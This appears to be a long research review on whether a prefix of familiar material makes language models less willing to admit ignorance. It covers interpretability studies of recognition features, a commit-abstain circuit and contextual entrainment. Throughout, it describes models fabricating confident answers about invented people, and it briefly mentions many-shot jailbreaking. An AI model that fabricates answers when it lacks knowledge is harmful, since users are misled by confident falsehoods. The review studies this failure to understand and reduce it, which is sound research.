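# Does familiar material in a long context make a language model less willing to say it does not know?

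## What it means for a model to abstain, and what a long context might change

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question because it does not know the answer or because the question has none. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and a chatbot answers questions by predicting one word after another. This produces fluent sentences whether or not the model knows the answer, so developers train their models to say when they do not know. But a model's reply depends on all the text it receives, including text unrelated to the question. A model that abstains when a question appears on its own may therefore answer the same question when it follows a long document or conversation.

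Suppose someone makes up an athlete, Tavish Orrelund, and asks a model which sport Orrelund played. The model correctly replies that it has no information about anyone of that name. In a new conversation, the same person first gives the model forty questions about famous athletes, such as which sport Serena Williams played or which sport Usain Bolt competed in, each with its correct answer, and then asks about Orrelund in the same words as before. If the model now answers "ice hockey", its abstention has eroded. The forty questions contain no information about Orrelund, so the model has no better grounds for an answer than it had the first time.

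The question about Orrelund is the target question, and we want to know whether the model answers it or abstains. Everything before it is the prefix. Here the prefix is familiar material, because these athletes appeared many times in the model's training data.

Erosion is a difference in how often the model abstains, measured over many invented names and many repetitions. A single changed reply isn't enough to show it, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and one "ice hockey" might have turned up without the forty questions. A model that says "I don't know" the first time and "I can't identify this athlete" the second has abstained twice, so that change doesn't count as erosion either. The names must be invented because a model that first abstained on a real but obscure rower and then named the right sport would have recovered something it knew. *Pre-training interventions,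 ex post facto* (2026), a study of what models believe, describes a simple precaution, which is to search the web for each made-up name and confirm that it matches nothing real.

### The context window and in-context learning

A model's context window is all the text it can use in producing a reply. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to a working memory, separate from the text used to train the model. The window holds the user's latest message, the system prompt (standing instructions), any documents or search results, earlier messages and replies, and the reply being written. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most of Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens. That is about 2,500 pages, based on Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates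 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

Forty short questions with their answers take up perhaps a thousand tokens, or 0.1% of a million-token window. The prefix about athletes therefore contains many examples but very little text, and adding examples may not have the same effect as adding text.

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while it reads a prefix, but its behaviour can still change. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe this in-context learning as the ability to pick up new patterns from examples in the prompt without updating the weights. Researchers call each example a shot. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, use a standard illustration in which the prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then gives "goodbye" alone for the model to complete.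 They argue that "in-context learning" should cover any case in which earlier text helps a model predict later text, from interpreting a pronoun to playing a role.

A model could learn from forty answered questions about athletes that the answers are brief and name sports. It could also learn to always answer, but the examples fit the rule "answer when you know the athlete" equally well. Only a question about someone the model doesn't know would separate the two rules, and the prefix contains no such question.

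### Abstention, safety refusal and the two errors

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention broadly as refusal to answer a query and treats it as a matter of degree. In a partial abstention, a model might say that it cannot answer and then guess anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large set of test questions, counts any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that points out what is wrong with the question. Some of its questions rest on a false premise, like the question about Orrelund, which assumes that there was such an athlete. Others have no agreed answer, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. Some leave out necessary information, such as one that asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's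 weight.

All of these questions are unanswerable in the sense used here, which is that abstaining is the correct response. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that better search and larger models will not eliminate such questions, because some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, cannot be found.

Safety refusal is different from admitting ignorance. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may well be able to explain it, but declines because the answer would do harm. Wen and colleagues count such refusals as abstention, while Kirichenko and colleagues treat them separately, and the narrower usage suits this report better. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, show how similar the two can look. They build pairs of requests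 from a single template, such as one that asks how to find somebody's phone number. If the person is fictional, there is no number to find. If the person is real, there may be a private number that the model should not help to find. "I can't help with that" could answer either request. The difference matters because many-shot jailbreaking, the best-known attack that relies on a long run of examples, works against safety refusal, and what holds for safety refusal may not hold for admissions of ignorance.

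A model can misjudge what it knows in two opposite ways. It can give a specific answer to an unanswerable question, which is fabrication, or abstain on a question it could have answered correctly, which is false abstention. Wrong answers to answerable questions are a further kind of mistake. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses "hallucination" for any confident answer that is not true, which covers both these and fabrications. Partial abstentions are awkward to classify. "I'm not certain, but I believe Orrelund played ice hockey" still names a sport for a man who never existed, so it is a fabrication, though a simple search for expressions of doubt would count it as an abstention.

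An evaluation has to count both fabrication and false abstention. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a model that refuses every question avoids mistakes but also gives no answers. Such a model would score perfectly on a test that asked only about invented athletes.

### Calibration and the decision to answer

When should a model answer, then? Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule that makes the choice exact. Let τ be a number between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and an abstention scores zero. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

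p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ,

so answering beats abstaining when p is greater than τ. With τ at 0.85, a correct answer earns only 0.15 and a mistake costs 0.85, and the model should speak only when it is more than 85 percent likely to be right.

The model has at best an estimate of p, its confidence, and the rule works only as well as that estimate. Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the model is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 times in 100 when its confidence is 70 percent. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, separate confidence in one particular answer from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all the possible answers. A prefix full of footballers might reduce a model's uncertainty about Orrelund by concentrating its guesses on football, without making it any more likely that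 he is a footballer.

A prefix could turn an abstention into an answer by lowering the model's threshold for answering or by raising its confidence. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 about a famous athlete's sport, 0.6 about an obscure rower's and 0.1 about Orrelund's, with a threshold of 0.5. It answers the first two questions and abstains on Orrelund. If the forty questions lower the threshold to 0.05, the model answers all three, although it still ranks them in the right order. This is a threshold shift, which makes the model more willing to answer everything but no worse at telling known from unknown. If the threshold instead stays at 0.5 and confidence about Orrelund rises to 0.7, above the 0.6 for the real rower, no threshold would let the model answer about the rower and abstain on Orrelund. This is discrimination loss, a weaker ability to tell known from unknown, and a stricter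 instruction about when to answer would not fix it.

### Five components of familiarity

The familiarity that builds up in a context has at least five components, so calling the prefix about athletes "familiar" is not specific enough. Ordinary documents and conversations tend to increase several of these components together.

One possible influence is the familiarity of the names. All forty athletes are familiar to the model, and models have internal patterns of activity, called known-entity features, that signal recognition of a name. A long run of familiar names might lead a model to treat the next name as familiar too.

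The prefix also puts "tennis", "football" and "ice hockey" in the context, where the model can copy them as answers. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) introduces the term contextual entrainment for the rise in a word's score merely because the word appeared earlier in the prompt. If that happens here, "ice hockey" becomes more likely relative to other replies, even when the model has not mistaken Orrelund for a familiar person.

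The forty questions contain no passages that look like evidence, but a prefix of ten pages of Olympic results would. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) distinguishes how informative such material is from how authoritative it looks. In its example, a panel of market indicators accompanies the question of whether a price will rise. The panel may contain a little information about the price, or it may only resemble the material analysts use to draw conclusions.

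Earlier answers are a separate component, whatever their topic. Forty solved sums placed before the question about Orrelund would not mention athletes or sports, but they would still be forty examples of a question being answered.

The last factor is length itself, which a prefix can have without any of the others. A hundred pages of unrelated contracts would add length but no athletes, sports or answered questions. Anthropic uses the phrase "context rot" for a decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. A model affected in this way might, for example, fail to apply an opening instruction to admit ignorance.

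Suppose a model fabricates a sport for 5 in 100 invented athletes when the question comes alone, and for 30 in 100 when it follows the forty questions. (These figures are made up.) The prefix matters, but it added recognised names, words to copy, earlier answers and length at once, and any one of them could have caused the rise. Going from forty questions to eighty does not help, because all four increase again. More than one component may also be involved. For example, words to copy might matter only once earlier answers have made the model ready to reply at all.

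Components of the prefix could also have opposite effects. Forty earlier answers might encourage the model to answer, while the contrast with forty famous names might make one unfamiliar name easier to spot. The fabrication rate might then hardly change, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the prefix had no effect.

The solution is to change one thing and hold the others fixed. Son and colleagues pair each request that a model should decline with a minimally different one that it should answer. Aggarwal keeps the format of the market panel but replaces its figures with false ones, arguing that the model's behaviour would not otherwise show whether it was responding to real information or only to the appearance of it. Factorial designs extend the same idea to familiarity as a whole by varying several components separately and in combination.

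### When more confidence is warranted

Some rises in confidence are justified, since people give a model documents so that it can answer questions it otherwise could not. If the prefix gives the dog's weight, the model should work out the dose. If the prefix contains a reliable report that a Tavish Orrelund kept goal for a handball club, the question has become answerable and "handball" is the right reply. *LLM Microscope* (2025) proposes that correct and relevant context should raise a model's confidence, while irrelevant context should raise it little or not at all. Erosion concerns unwarranted rises, in which the model becomes more willing to answer although the added text gives it no adequate reason to. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) identifies a related gap in earlier research, namely whether abstention changes with the form of the context when the model's knowledge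 stays the same.

Even for the athletes, the line between warranted and unwarranted increases in confidence is not perfectly sharp. Forty questions about sportspeople suggest that the next name also belongs to a sportsperson. If ten of the forty played football, a sensible reader who had never heard of Orrelund might reasonably raise their estimate of the chance that Orrelund played football to about one in four. That is still far below a threshold of one half, so it would not justify answering "football" without qualification.

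The forty brief answers in the example do not show that the user wants the model to guess. They were all correct, so they are at least as good a sign that the user wants correct answers. Guessing would be what the user wanted if the user had explicitly asked for a best guess, but the user did not. Kalai and colleagues hold that a reliable model should guess when given such an instruction and abstain without one. They propose stating the penalty for mistakes alongside the question, so that the model need not infer it.

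## How a model decides internally whether to answer

The question about Tavish Orrelund differs from the one about Serena Williams by only a few tokens, but a well-trained model abstains on the first and answers the second. Researchers have partly traced how this small difference changes the reply. Most of their prompts contain a single short question, so they describe the decision that a long prefix would have to change.

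A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information already at a token and add the result. After the last layer, the list at the final token of the prompt determines a score for every possible next token. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tends to occur with a recognisable concept, such as sport or an unfamiliar name. Researchers test whether a feature affects the reply by strengthening or weakening it while the model runs, which they call steering.

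### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, decides whether to answer. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million interpretable features and used it to map which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt. Because the copy is imperfect, they tested the maps by steering the real model.

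In one prompt, the researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer. The name was unfamiliar to the model. In the chat format, its reply was an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of such a person. When the researchers removed the chat formatting and gave the model only the start of a sentence, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball".

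The map for the chat prompt contains two competing paths. In one, features related to sport raise the scores of words that name sports. In the other, "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions a premise or reports a lack of information, raise the score of an apology. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that fire on all kinds of chat prompts, so they appear to be on by default. Unfamiliar-name features strengthen them further. These also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, because the name's ordinary tokens and a general first-name feature are enough to activate them. For Batkin, the path to an apology is stronger.

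When the model is asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate known-entity and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features. With the default suppressed, the sport path determines the output and the model replies "Basketball". On this account, the model abstains unless something in the prompt triggers recognition, so it needs no positive evidence that a name is unknown.

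Steering mostly confirmed the map. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model abstain, although the map suggested it might. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' ordinary activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They add that their method satisfactorily explains about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes, which show that a mechanism exists in some contexts.

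The model also makes a mistake without any steering that is more relevant to long contexts. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it answered that it could not confidently name one. None of the known-answer features were active on the Batson prompt, and switching them on made the model invent an answer. Several were active on the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than for Jordan. Weakening them substantially raised the activity of the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model abstain.

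Recognising a name, even weakly, can stop a model from saying it does not know a particular fact. If forty questions about famous athletes made the name Orrelund seem weakly familiar too, the model might answer for the same reason.

### Recognition features in Gemma

The idea that models have features for known and unknown entities comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every one wrong, and they discarded the rest.

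At the last token of each name, the researchers looked for features that were active much more often for known entities than for unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features made this distinction for all four types of entity. For example, the known-entity feature responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-entity feature responded to the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*. Both features came from the base model, which had not been trained as a chatbot. Steering them still changed how often the chat version abstained, so chatbot training seems to have linked abstention to a recognition signal that already existed.

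Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly overall, although in one example it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown after it had previously declined to answer. A prefix that reduces abstention would have to shift the model in the same direction as the second intervention, which had only a small effect.

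A feature may not have the same effect in normal operation as it does under steering. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined the two Gemma features. They reproduced the steering effect, with abstention rising from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities, but such steering pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set the unknown-entity feature to a high but natural value, and only at the name, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

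Che and Li then exchanged feature values between matched questions. In one version, they gave a question about an unknown entity the feature value from a question about a known one. If the feature determined whether the model answered, the model should answer the unknown-entity question as readily as the known-entity one. Exchanging the unknown-entity feature removed about 7% of the natural difference in abstention, and exchanging the known-entity feature removed about 20%. Neither result was clearly different from zero. These exchanges are closer than steering to what a prefix could do, since a prefix can only produce feature values that arise from text.

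Recognition may still matter, because the relevant signal may be spread over many features. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, which runs from the model's average internal state for unknown entities to its average for known ones. Giving an unknown entity the value of a known one along this direction removed 61% of the difference in Gemma 2 2B but only 7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The reverse exchange reproduced 27% of the difference in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Llama therefore stopped answering when a known name was made to look unfamiliar, but mostly kept abstaining when an unknown name was made to look familiar. The 7% could be an underestimate, because later components may have compensated for the change and the exchange altered only one token at one layer.

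Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that a simple classifier could separate questions about invented places and things from questions about real ones without error from the fifth layer of Gemma 2 2B onwards. The invented names were often obvious, such as the country of "Norlandia", so this was a fairly easy test. But when the researchers added the direction that separated the two groups to the model's internal state, the model abstained less often and fabricated more often. This failed steering shows that information about a name can be present in the model without determining its reply.

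### The commit-abstain margin

The studies of recognition start from the name. Another approach starts from the reply and works backwards. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, divide all possible first tokens of a reply into those that open an abstention and those that do not. They then define the commit-abstain margin, Δ, for a prompt:

Δ = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token).

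If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. If it is negative, the model leans towards abstaining. As a made-up example, suppose that after the question about Orrelund the best answering token, "Ice", scores 14 and the best abstaining token, "Unfortunately", scores 16, so Δ is −2. A prefix that raised the score of "Ice" by 3 would bring Δ to 1, even if the model's recognition of the name and the score for abstaining did not change.

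Nguyen and colleagues calculated the margin for ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on three sets of questions. The first set contains open questions, some with no definite answer. The second pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer. The third requires several steps of reasoning from documents, and its unanswerable cases lack a necessary document. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases, so in these tests the first token was a good predictor of whether the full reply would give an answer.

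AUROC measures how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The mean AUROC was 0.811, and the scores ranged from 0.640 to 0.913. The models therefore distinguished the two kinds of question fairly well, but on average 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

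The margin is useful for tracing causes because it is approximately a sum. Each attention head and each MLP adds its own contribution to the residual stream, so

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ,

where each v is the contribution of one component and κ collects a few remaining terms. A positive v pushes towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They also applied pressure first to open all the gates and then to close them all. A component whose gate stayed open despite the pressure to close counts as commitment-promoting. One whose gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open counts as abstention-promoting. Together these make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which contained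 a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

Components that promote committing to an answer tend to sit in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. About two-thirds of the way through the layers, every model had more than twice as many commitment-promoting components as abstention-promoting ones, and the numbers were close to equal only near the end. As the researchers describe it, commitment accumulates, and later corrections often fail to reverse it.

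As the model computes one next token, this accumulation happens across its layers at the final token of the prompt, not along the context. The number of layers is the same regardless of prompt length. Earlier text might still change what each component contributes, but the circuit study gives no evidence that readiness to answer grows as the context gets longer.

When Nguyen and colleagues removed abstention-promoting components, the models answered more often but ranked the questions almost as well as before (AUROC fell by only 0.03), which is close to a pure threshold shift. Removing commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more often, which is surprising given the name, but AUROC fell by 0.17, a much larger loss of discrimination. These components evidently help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones as well as pushing the models towards an answer. A rise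 in fabrications after a long prefix could therefore come from interference with either group, and the fabrication rate alone would not show which.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network that takes the separate contributions of the circuit's components and estimates whether the question is answerable. Deciding whether to answer by this estimate, rather than by the sign of the margin, raised accuracy from about 69% to 81% and reduced false abstentions from 32% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The estimate also outperformed the margin for every model on two sets of questions that the network had not been trained on. Adding the contributions into a single margin evidently discards useful information.

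The policy mostly corrected excessive caution and reduced fabrications less. Before the change, the models wrongly answered about 30% of the unanswerable questions in the test set. With an accuracy of 81% after the change, they would still wrongly answer about 24%, if the set was evenly split between answerable and unanswerable questions, as the published error rates imply.

### A model that answers by default

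Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default, and this default is switched off when the model recognises something. In the commit-abstain circuit, the pressure to answer builds up first, and abstention comes later as a correction. These accounts are compatible if the first describes what a model does when it recognises nothing and the second describes only the order of the layers at which components act. But there is also evidence that the default differs between models.

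In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 784 factual questions. Of these, 488 were about events after the model's training ended, 153 were about obscure facts that probably appeared in its training data, and the rest were about well-known facts. The model answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and abstained on 147, all of them about events after training. It got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and never abstained on them. Abstention in this model therefore seems to depend on a cue, such as a recent year in the question, and hardly at all on whether the model knows the fact.

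Kazei used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that raises the score of "As", the usual first word of the model's abstentions ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023"). The feature was active on every abstention. Kazei found no similar feature for fabrications and other wrong answers, since the strongest candidates reflected only the topic or phrasing of the question. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and abstains only as an exception, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature for wrong answers might still exist elsewhere, because the search covered one autoencoder at one layer, and that autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's state. The pattern of abstentions is stronger evidence for Kazei's conclusion because it does not depend on the autoencoder.

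When Kazei steered the model by strengthening the feature, the first token became the opening of an abstention on all 30 questions tried. But only about a third of the full replies were abstentions, because the model often began with "As of" and then gave an answer. The close match that Nguyen and colleagues found between first tokens and full replies may therefore not hold when something changes only the first token.

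Kazei attributes whether a model answers or abstains by default to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into a chatbot. Llama 3.2 3B got about as many questions right as Qwen3-1.7B, but it abstained on 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei notes that the Llama 3 models were trained to decline questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Claude as a model that abstains by default. The case for Gemma looks weaker, since in Che and Li's tests Gemma 2 2B abstained, without steering, on only a third of the questions about entities it did not know.

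### Familiarity is not reliability

Recognition plays a role in all of these accounts, but recognising a name is different from knowing the answer to a question about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both in four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models, using prompts about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Statistics computed from the model's internal activity before it replied separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00, even in the smallest model.

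Reliability developed much more slowly. Brzezinka asked each model five times about each of 42 famous athletes and counted an athlete only if all five answers were fully correct. From the smallest model to the largest, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19. More lenient grading gave 6, 16, 24 and 33, partly because the strict grading penalised answers cut off by the length limit. In a typical error, a model correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won. All four models had a nearly perfect internal signal of familiarity, yet in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they abstained twice and hedged once.

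The Bielik models had the information they needed to abstain on invented athletes but almost never did. In another study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) compared twelve models and found that only Gemma-4-12B abstained without steering. Moving that model's state along a single direction for familiarity raised its abstention rate on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and moving it the other way reduced the rate on unknown ones from 73% to zero. Che and Li's distinction between steering a reply and explaining it applies here too. Still, the contrast with Bielik suggests that a change in familiarity can affect abstention only in a model whose training has connected the two.

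Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that even a good internal signal tracks whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. They divided the wrong answers of two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, into those that rested on a strong association with the subject and those that had little connection to it. For instance, a model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because he is closely linked with the city, or it may guess a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about. To sort the answers, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

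In Llama 3 8B, detectors that use the model's internal state or confidence identified the unconnected guesses well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For the errors that came from associations, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69, sometimes no better than chance. After Cheang and colleagues trained the model to abstain on the unconnected guesses, it abstained on 82% of them, but the same kind of training on the association errors led it to abstain on only 33%. Association errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of all answers, compared with 1% for the least popular.

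Their general conclusion may be too strong, because some models do carry information about whether their answers are correct. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma model that distinguished correct answers from mistakes with an AUROC of 0.73. Kazei found that on two sets of trivia questions, the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness 21 to 25 percentage points better than the question text did. The margin for Qwen3-1.7B on one of those sets was about 4 points. But the signal of correctness is less dependable than the signal of familiarity, and a model that relies on familiarity will tend to answer too readily about people it has heard of.

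If a model is asked about Orrelund, an invented athlete, without the prefix, a fabricated answer should resemble the unconnected guesses, which are easier to detect and to train away. A prefix full of footballers might make both harder if it linked Orrelund with football so strongly that guessing began to look like recall. Cheang and colleagues studied associations learned in training, so their results don't show whether a few pages of context can have the same effect.

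### How familiar names elsewhere could reach the decision

The experiments described so far examine how a model treats the name in the question, but they do not vary how many familiar names come before it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examines how conversational history traps models, including in hallucination and refusal. However, it measures hallucination on trivia questions that have answers, and its examples of refusal are responses to harmful or insulting requests. Its results therefore bear more directly on wrong answers and safety refusal than on admitting ignorance about an invented person. The following explanations of how the forty athletes could affect the decision about Orrelund are hypotheses.

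When the model begins its reply, attention heads at the final token can draw on the whole context, so they might carry forward a known-entity signal from the tokens for Serena Williams and Usain Bolt. That signal could suppress the "can't answer" features even though it had nothing to do with Orrelund. Ferrando and colleagues give this some support. They found that the heads that extract facts about an entity attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and that strengthening the known-entity feature increases this attention. Each head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, so more attention to the famous names leaves less for Orrelund.

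One objection is that attention is selective. A model that readily confused the person in the question with people mentioned earlier would also give Bolt's sport when asked about Williams, and capable models rarely do so. The hypothesis therefore requires the general signal of recognition to spread from one name to another without the specific facts spreading too. An experimenter could test this by blocking attention from the final token to the famous names and leaving everything else unchanged. If the model then abstained on Orrelund again, the spread of that signal would be a likely cause of its earlier failure to abstain.

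The model may instead be recognising the topic. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features which suppress abstention can represent known topics as well as known entities. After forty questions about athletes, the model's state at the name "Orrelund" might represent a familiar topic, and the Karpathy example shows that a weak signal can be enough to suppress abstention. If so, forty questions about famous chemists should reduce abstention on Orrelund less than forty about athletes.

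The Batkin prompt is some evidence against this idea. It was explicitly about sport, and features related to sport were active, yet the model abstained. For the idea to hold, the forty questions would have to add something that just mentioning the topic does not. Che and Li's exchanges also suggest how large the effect might be. Giving an unknown name the full familiarity value of a known one removed 61% of the difference in abstention in Gemma, or about 17 percentage points, but only about 3 points in Llama. A prefix that made Orrelund look slightly more familiar would presumably have a smaller effect, unless it also acted at other tokens or layers.

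The prefix could also weaken the model's default of not answering without making anyone look familiar. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "can't answer" features depend on features that respond to the chat format, and the model named a sport for Batkin when that format was missing. Forty questions with answers look more like a quiz sheet than a conversation. If they reduced the activity of the chat features near the end of the prompt, the "can't answer" features would be less active for every question, which would be a threshold shift. Forty questions about obscure people in the same layout would then have the same effect as forty about famous athletes.

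This last hypothesis predicts that the prefix will affect some models more than others. Qwen3-1.7B seems to have no general default of abstaining for the prefix to weaken. It would already answer the question about Orrelund without a prefix, and adding one could reduce only the abstentions that a recent date triggers. Models such as Llama 3.2 3B abstain far more often, so a prefix could reduce their abstentions more.

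## How words and facts already in the context prime an answer

Many experiments confirm contextual entrainment, in which a language model becomes more likely to produce words that are already in its context. Far fewer address whether this effect can make a model answer a question, such as the one about Tavish Orrelund, when it would otherwise have said it didn't know.

### How much a word gains from appearing earlier

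Let q be a question, c some text placed before it, and w a word that appears in c. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, write the effect of the text on the word as

Δ(w) = log P(w | c, q) − log P(w | q),

where P(w | q) is the probability that the model's next word is w when it sees the question alone. A positive Δ means that the earlier text has made the word more likely.

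Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, give the example "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true but irrelevant to the second, yet it raises the probability of "Tokyo" as the next word. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the probability rises from 0.0002 to 0.01. Then Δ is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9. "Beijing" might still have a probability of 0.95, in which case the model answers correctly and the increase for "Tokyo" goes unnoticed. For Orrelund, there is no right answer that could remain more likely than the primed one.

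Niu and colleagues, who named the effect in *Llama See, Llama Do*, tested four kinds of context on GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion weights. For a question about what colour mangoes are inside, the related context was a statement that bananas are white inside, and the counterfactual one was that they are green inside. The irrelevant context named the capital of Canada, and the random one was a single word, such as "Promotion". In every case the word from the context became more likely. These words typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could multiply them by 10 to 100. Because this happened even with random words, the effect doesn't require a connection in meaning. Meaning does affect its size, since false statements raised the probabilities more than true ones.

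Text placed before a question can raise or lower a model's score for the correct answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a question about the capital of Germany. Adding "The capital of France is Paris" raises the score of "Berlin" by 1.8, presumably because it shows what kind of answer is expected. Adding "Computers are useful" lowers it by 1.1. The researchers traced part of this drop to a few attention heads that normally attend to the question. When irrelevant text comes first, these heads shift some of their attention to it and contribute less to the correct answer's score. Blocking about ten heads from attending to the irrelevant text restored 57% of the accuracy lost on four tasks.

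This loss of support from the question might also make the model less likely to abstain. The evidence that Orrelund is unknown comes from the question too, so a prefix that draws attention away from the question could weaken that evidence. This is speculation, since Kukreja and colleagues measured support only for correct answers.

### Whole sentences and larger models

Liu and Chu extended the measure from words to sentences by averaging Δ over a sentence's tokens. For example, they might tell a model that Paris is part of France, ask which country Tokyo is in, and calculate how much more likely the model is to reply with the sentence about Paris. They found the effect in 26 models from seven families. In the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B, each token of the earlier sentence became about eight times as likely on average. This figure somewhat overstates the danger because it scores each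 token as though the model had already written the ones before it, and "France" is easy to predict after "Paris is part of".

The models' replies also became less accurate. When Liu and Chu let the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B answer freely, its accuracy was 79.2% without context and 73.0% after a true statement about something else. After a false statement about the subject of the question, such as that Tokyo is part of France, accuracy fell to 55.3%. This last drop may come partly from the model treating the false statement as true rather than copying from it. The base version's accuracy fell much further, to 44.7% after a true statement and 22.4% after a false one, while the chatbot version of Mistral 7B lost no accuracy after a true statement. Chatbot training therefore seems to offer some protection, but not against every kind of context.

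Larger models are less prone to repeat an earlier sentence, but the improvement is modest. Among the Qwen3 models, the average gain per token fell from 3.91 in the smallest (0.6 billion weights) to 3.35 in the largest (32 billion). Even the smaller gain is a nearly thirtyfold rise. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found opposite trends for different contexts in two older model families. Between the smallest and largest models in one family, the pull of a related fact fell from 7.06 to 3.90, while that of a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

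The prefix about athletes consists of related facts, so on this evidence a larger model should copy from it less. But a larger model may be more sensitive to the topic. When Liu and Chu put an opinion in the context, other statements of opinion that were not in the context also became more likely, and the increase was greater in larger models. The largest model in either study had 72 billion weights, so neither shows how strong these effects are in the leading models of December 2026.

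### Which attention heads do the copying

Niu and colleagues searched the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B for a small set whose removal would reduce entrainment. For questions about capital cities, they found 36. With all heads working, mentioning another country's capital raised that capital's score from 8.75 to 12.99 and moved it from about 1,757th place among possible next tokens to about 38th. With the 36 heads switched off, the score rose only from 7.87 to 8.01, and the model's other abilities declined only slightly.

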